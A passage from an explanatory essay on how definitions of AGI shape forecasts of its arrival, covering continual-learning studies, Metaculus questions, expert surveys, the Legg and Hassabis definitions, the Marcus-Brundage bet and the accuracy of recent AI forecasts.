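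Those scores are less informative about learning than they seem. An agent passes an assignment only if it meets every item on a checklist, 27 on average, and after one failure all later assignments in the sequence also count as failed. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. In the sequences where it had passed every earlier assignment, it passed 66% of the second assignments, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. The low total therefore reflects repeated chances to fail, not steadily worse performance. The exam's designers also note that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would take a separate run that resets the agent's memory before each sequence. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, between agents that work through 100 subtasks in order and agents that do each one independently.

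### Models that change in use

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared storing experience with changing the model's weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or correcting faulty queries to one database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

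Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised it to 51.6%. With past attempts in context, the model looked up less information but often skipped checks that the new task needed. The weight updates partly restored those checks.

Changing the weights therefore helped, but much less than remembering past attempts did. The method would also be hard to use in an office, because the model made 16 attempts at each task in every round and each attempt needed a score. An automatic grader provided the scores, but no founder would mark 16 drafts of every report. Most earlier methods that update weights during use reset them after a single task or a fixed set of tasks.

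Narrower systems have learned over much longer periods. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using data on 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But these models only had to learn new versions of the same task, while an office assistant has to learn the founder's taste without getting worse at invoices, law or arithmetic.

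According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Rich Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" and credits the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He has expertise in this question and also a financial interest in the answer, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Current AI agents can learn unfamiliar rules from experience and use them in later sessions, as long as the harness keeps good records. In short text games, the best agents do this much better than the average student. They still hold on to early mistakes and sometimes turn one failure into a general rule. None of these studies shows a general-purpose model that changes its own weights over months of ordinary work, keeps improving at the job and retains its other skills. The longest run in *Continual Learning Exam* took about 102 working hours, while a full-time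 assistant works about 1,000 hours in six months.

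## How the meaning of "general" changes forecasts

If AGI has to keep learning on the job for months, it will probably arrive later than if it only has to do well on short tasks. Forecasters who define AGI differently can therefore give dates a decade apart while agreeing about how quickly AI is improving, or give the same year for different events.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. The weaker is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the stronger is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

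| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on questions such as what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the case because it's too big" | High scores on exam questions in many fields |
| Problem-solving | A maths score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, a US college entrance exam | High scores on programming problems from job interviews |
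| Other | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | A robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

The two questions also set different human standards. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* quotes the weaker question's description of its tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". For the stronger question, Metaculus requires only that "at least some humans" could complete the tasks. The difference between the two forecasts therefore can't be attributed to the robot requirement alone.

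Someone who thinks general intelligence doesn't need a body could believe that AGI will exist for years before the stronger question resolves. The robot criterion is also a narrow test of dexterity because it involves only one task.

In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2033 for the stronger question (Barnett, 2020) and August 2027 for the weaker one. By early 2026, the stronger question's median had moved about a year earlier, to September 2032, while the weaker question's had moved eight months later, to April 2028. The medians could move in opposite directions because the two questions describe different events. By early December 2026, the stronger question's median had moved earlier again, to April 15, 2030.

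The forecast date for the weaker question may have moved later because of its Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can change the questions, while an exam's questions are fixed. Metaculus's administrators have ruled that the judges must be reasonably well informed, so GPT-4.5's success in an ordinary Turing test didn't meet this criterion. The Loebner contest has ended, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will stage a suitable test.

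Some people doubt that even the stronger question describes AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small play-money market, gives a 76% chance that the system which resolves the question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, could meet all the criteria.

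### All tasks or all occupations

The best-known example of wording changing a forecast comes from a 2023 survey by the group AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

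The median dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

The answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the definition requires only that machines "could be built", not that anyone would use them. Some respondents may have answered about deployment anyway. Others may have thought of "tasks" as short, separate pieces of work, until the question about occupations reminded them that a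 surgeon or a head teacher also has to learn from colleagues, take responsibility and deal with the unexpected.

The form of the question also affected forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a given probability of success, while others gave the probability of success by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

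The medians also don't show how unsure the respondents were. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to the two questions and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the uncertainty much better than either median, although combining the questions obscures the disagreement between the answers to them.

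Both medians were earlier than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The researchers were probably still too cautious. In the next survey, from December 2024, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one in September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes proof.

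More recent surveys often ask about AI's effects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

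LEAP also shows how easily readers can mistake one event for another. Its organisers had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would answer "23%", even though they were also certain that most of the panel would not. The organisers corrected the wording, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

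### Legg, Hassabis and a bet

The forecasts of Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still work together, appear to agree. On November 25, 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In October, Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts that at roughly 2028 or 2029.

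But the two men mean different things by AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers all of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In that earlier interview, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's definition, with its general-relativity test, is much closer to full AGI.

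If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, Legg's interval would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis expects something very similar at least two years sooner. Legg may have shortened the interval since that interview, as he has raised his odds for minimal AGI. But going by their public statements, they disagree by several years about when the same event will happen, and their shared use of the word "AGI" makes them appear to agree.

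Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoided this problem by betting on a list of ten tasks. Brundage gave Marcus 10:1 odds that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, though people sometimes accept bad odds to make a point in public.

The bet has about a year left, and there doesn't seem to be an official count of completed tasks. Some of the tasks look within reach or already done. One is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the task asks for arbitrary proofs. Three others are much harder: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

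Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so a system that did the other seven perfectly would still have to do one of those three, which almost no human can. Several readers complained about this when the bet appeared, and one asked whether a single lucky success would count. Marcus replied to a question about ambiguous films that the judges had "broad discretion", so even with a list of ten tasks, part of the definition of "general" is left to them. They may also have to decide whether a famous proof counts as a scientific discovery.

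### The arithmetic of added requirements

Adding a requirement to a definition can lower the probability of AGI by a given date or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. For a definition that requires both digital generality and manual dexterity,

P(both) = P(digital generality) × P(dexterity, given digital generality)

Legg's 65% can stand in for the first term. For the second, suppose that if digital generality arrives before 2028, there is a 30% chance that robots will match human dexterity by then too. This figure is purely illustrative. The result is

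0.65 × 0.30 = 0.195

The same person could therefore put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 65% if AGI doesn't have to do physical tasks, or at just under 20% if it does.

The second term has to be conditional. An AI that could do most mental tasks might also help design better robots, so digital generality could make dexterity more likely. Multiplying two separate forecasts as if they were unrelated would then give too low an answer.

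The same calculation can be repeated for later dates. Every input in this table except Legg's 65% is invented.

| Before | Digital generality | Dexterity, given digital generality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 65% | 30% | 19.5% |
| 2030 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 2033 | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |

The probability of digital generality passes 50% before 2028, but that of the combination doesn't until about 2031. A forecaster who also required lasting learning or originality would get an even later date.

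A forecast depends as much on how many requirements a system must meet as on what they are. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of mastering each of ten unrelated tasks by some date. The chance that it masters all ten is only 11%, while the chance that it masters at least eight is 68%. But if all ten depended on one underlying ability, so that a system could do either all of them or none, both figures would be 80%. The dispute over whether benchmark scores share a common factor therefore affects forecasts.

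A commenter on *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* suggests asking people to forecast the components of AGI separately, such as continual learning, planning and the generation of creative ideas, and guesses that most people would then give later dates for the whole. That seems likely, and it might correct some overconfidence, but it could also overcorrect. If five components are independent and each has an 80% chance of being achieved, the chance of achieving all five is 33%, and a forecaster could get a lower number by dividing them into ten.

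### Were precise questions forecast better?

Marcus and Brundage's list and Metaculus's criteria both reflect a hope that precise questions will produce better forecasts than vague ones. Todd, who writes about AI and had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked how forecasts from the previous 18 months had turned out. His results are not encouraging for that idea.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
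|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
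| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. The forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low, but by much less. The broadest prediction, that the economy would carry on more or less as normal, was right.

That prediction was also the easiest to get right, because it assumed that things would stay roughly as they were and many outcomes would count as "large". Forecasts on broader questions were not always more accurate. The survey respondents who expected to wait until 2054 for a famous mathematical proof were wrong by almost three decades.

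A better explanation may be that some outcomes depend on more than better models. A benchmark score can jump as soon as a developer finishes a new model, but GDP changes only after companies have bought the model, reorganised their work around it and got more done. A forecaster who underestimates the technology can therefore still be right about the economy.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often assumed a rate between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress steadily multiplies a score, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

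By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He could do this only because the questions had clear answers. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A prediction of "AGI by 2030" without a definition can never be resolved, because a forecaster who is wrong can always say they meant something else. So far, the benefit of precise questions has been that forecasters find out sooner that they were wrong.

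### Keeping, dropping or replacing the term

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving would keep the term "AGI". He compares working towards AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area, which has no exact boundary, though a driver can still know that they are going the right way. This is a fair defence of the term when AGI is far off. It is less helpful now that people argue about whether AGI has arrived, because settling that question requires a more precise definition.

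Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They think the term creates an illusion of agreement and lets researchers put off deciding what their systems are for. They would prefer more specific and more varied goals, chosen with the help of a wider range of people. This would remove a lot of confusion from research, but forecasters would still need a way to describe a system that could do nearly everything, because a government couldn't learn from a list of a hundred specific goals what would happen if one system met all of them in the same year.

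Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI should be understood as a "normal technology", want people to focus on its specific effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told an AI conference in July that no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Models had improved faster than almost anyone expected for two years without large effects on GDP or employment, which supports his claim. But he makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. Many people who expect AGI soon also expect AI to improve itself, so the exception covers much of their disagreement with him.

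People also disagree when asked about specific capabilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

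The second comparison is less straightforward than the first because "my own work" means programming to one person and roofing to another, so they are again forecasting different events. The Nobel question means much the same thing to everyone, yet the gap is still 52 percentage points. This fits Sarma and colleagues' finding that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

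Forecasting only the effects also has a practical drawback, since effects can come too late to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues instead want governments to choose observable triggers for revising their plans. One example is an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Another is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments could use either trigger without defining AGI, but they would still need to specify what counts as "substantially" automated.
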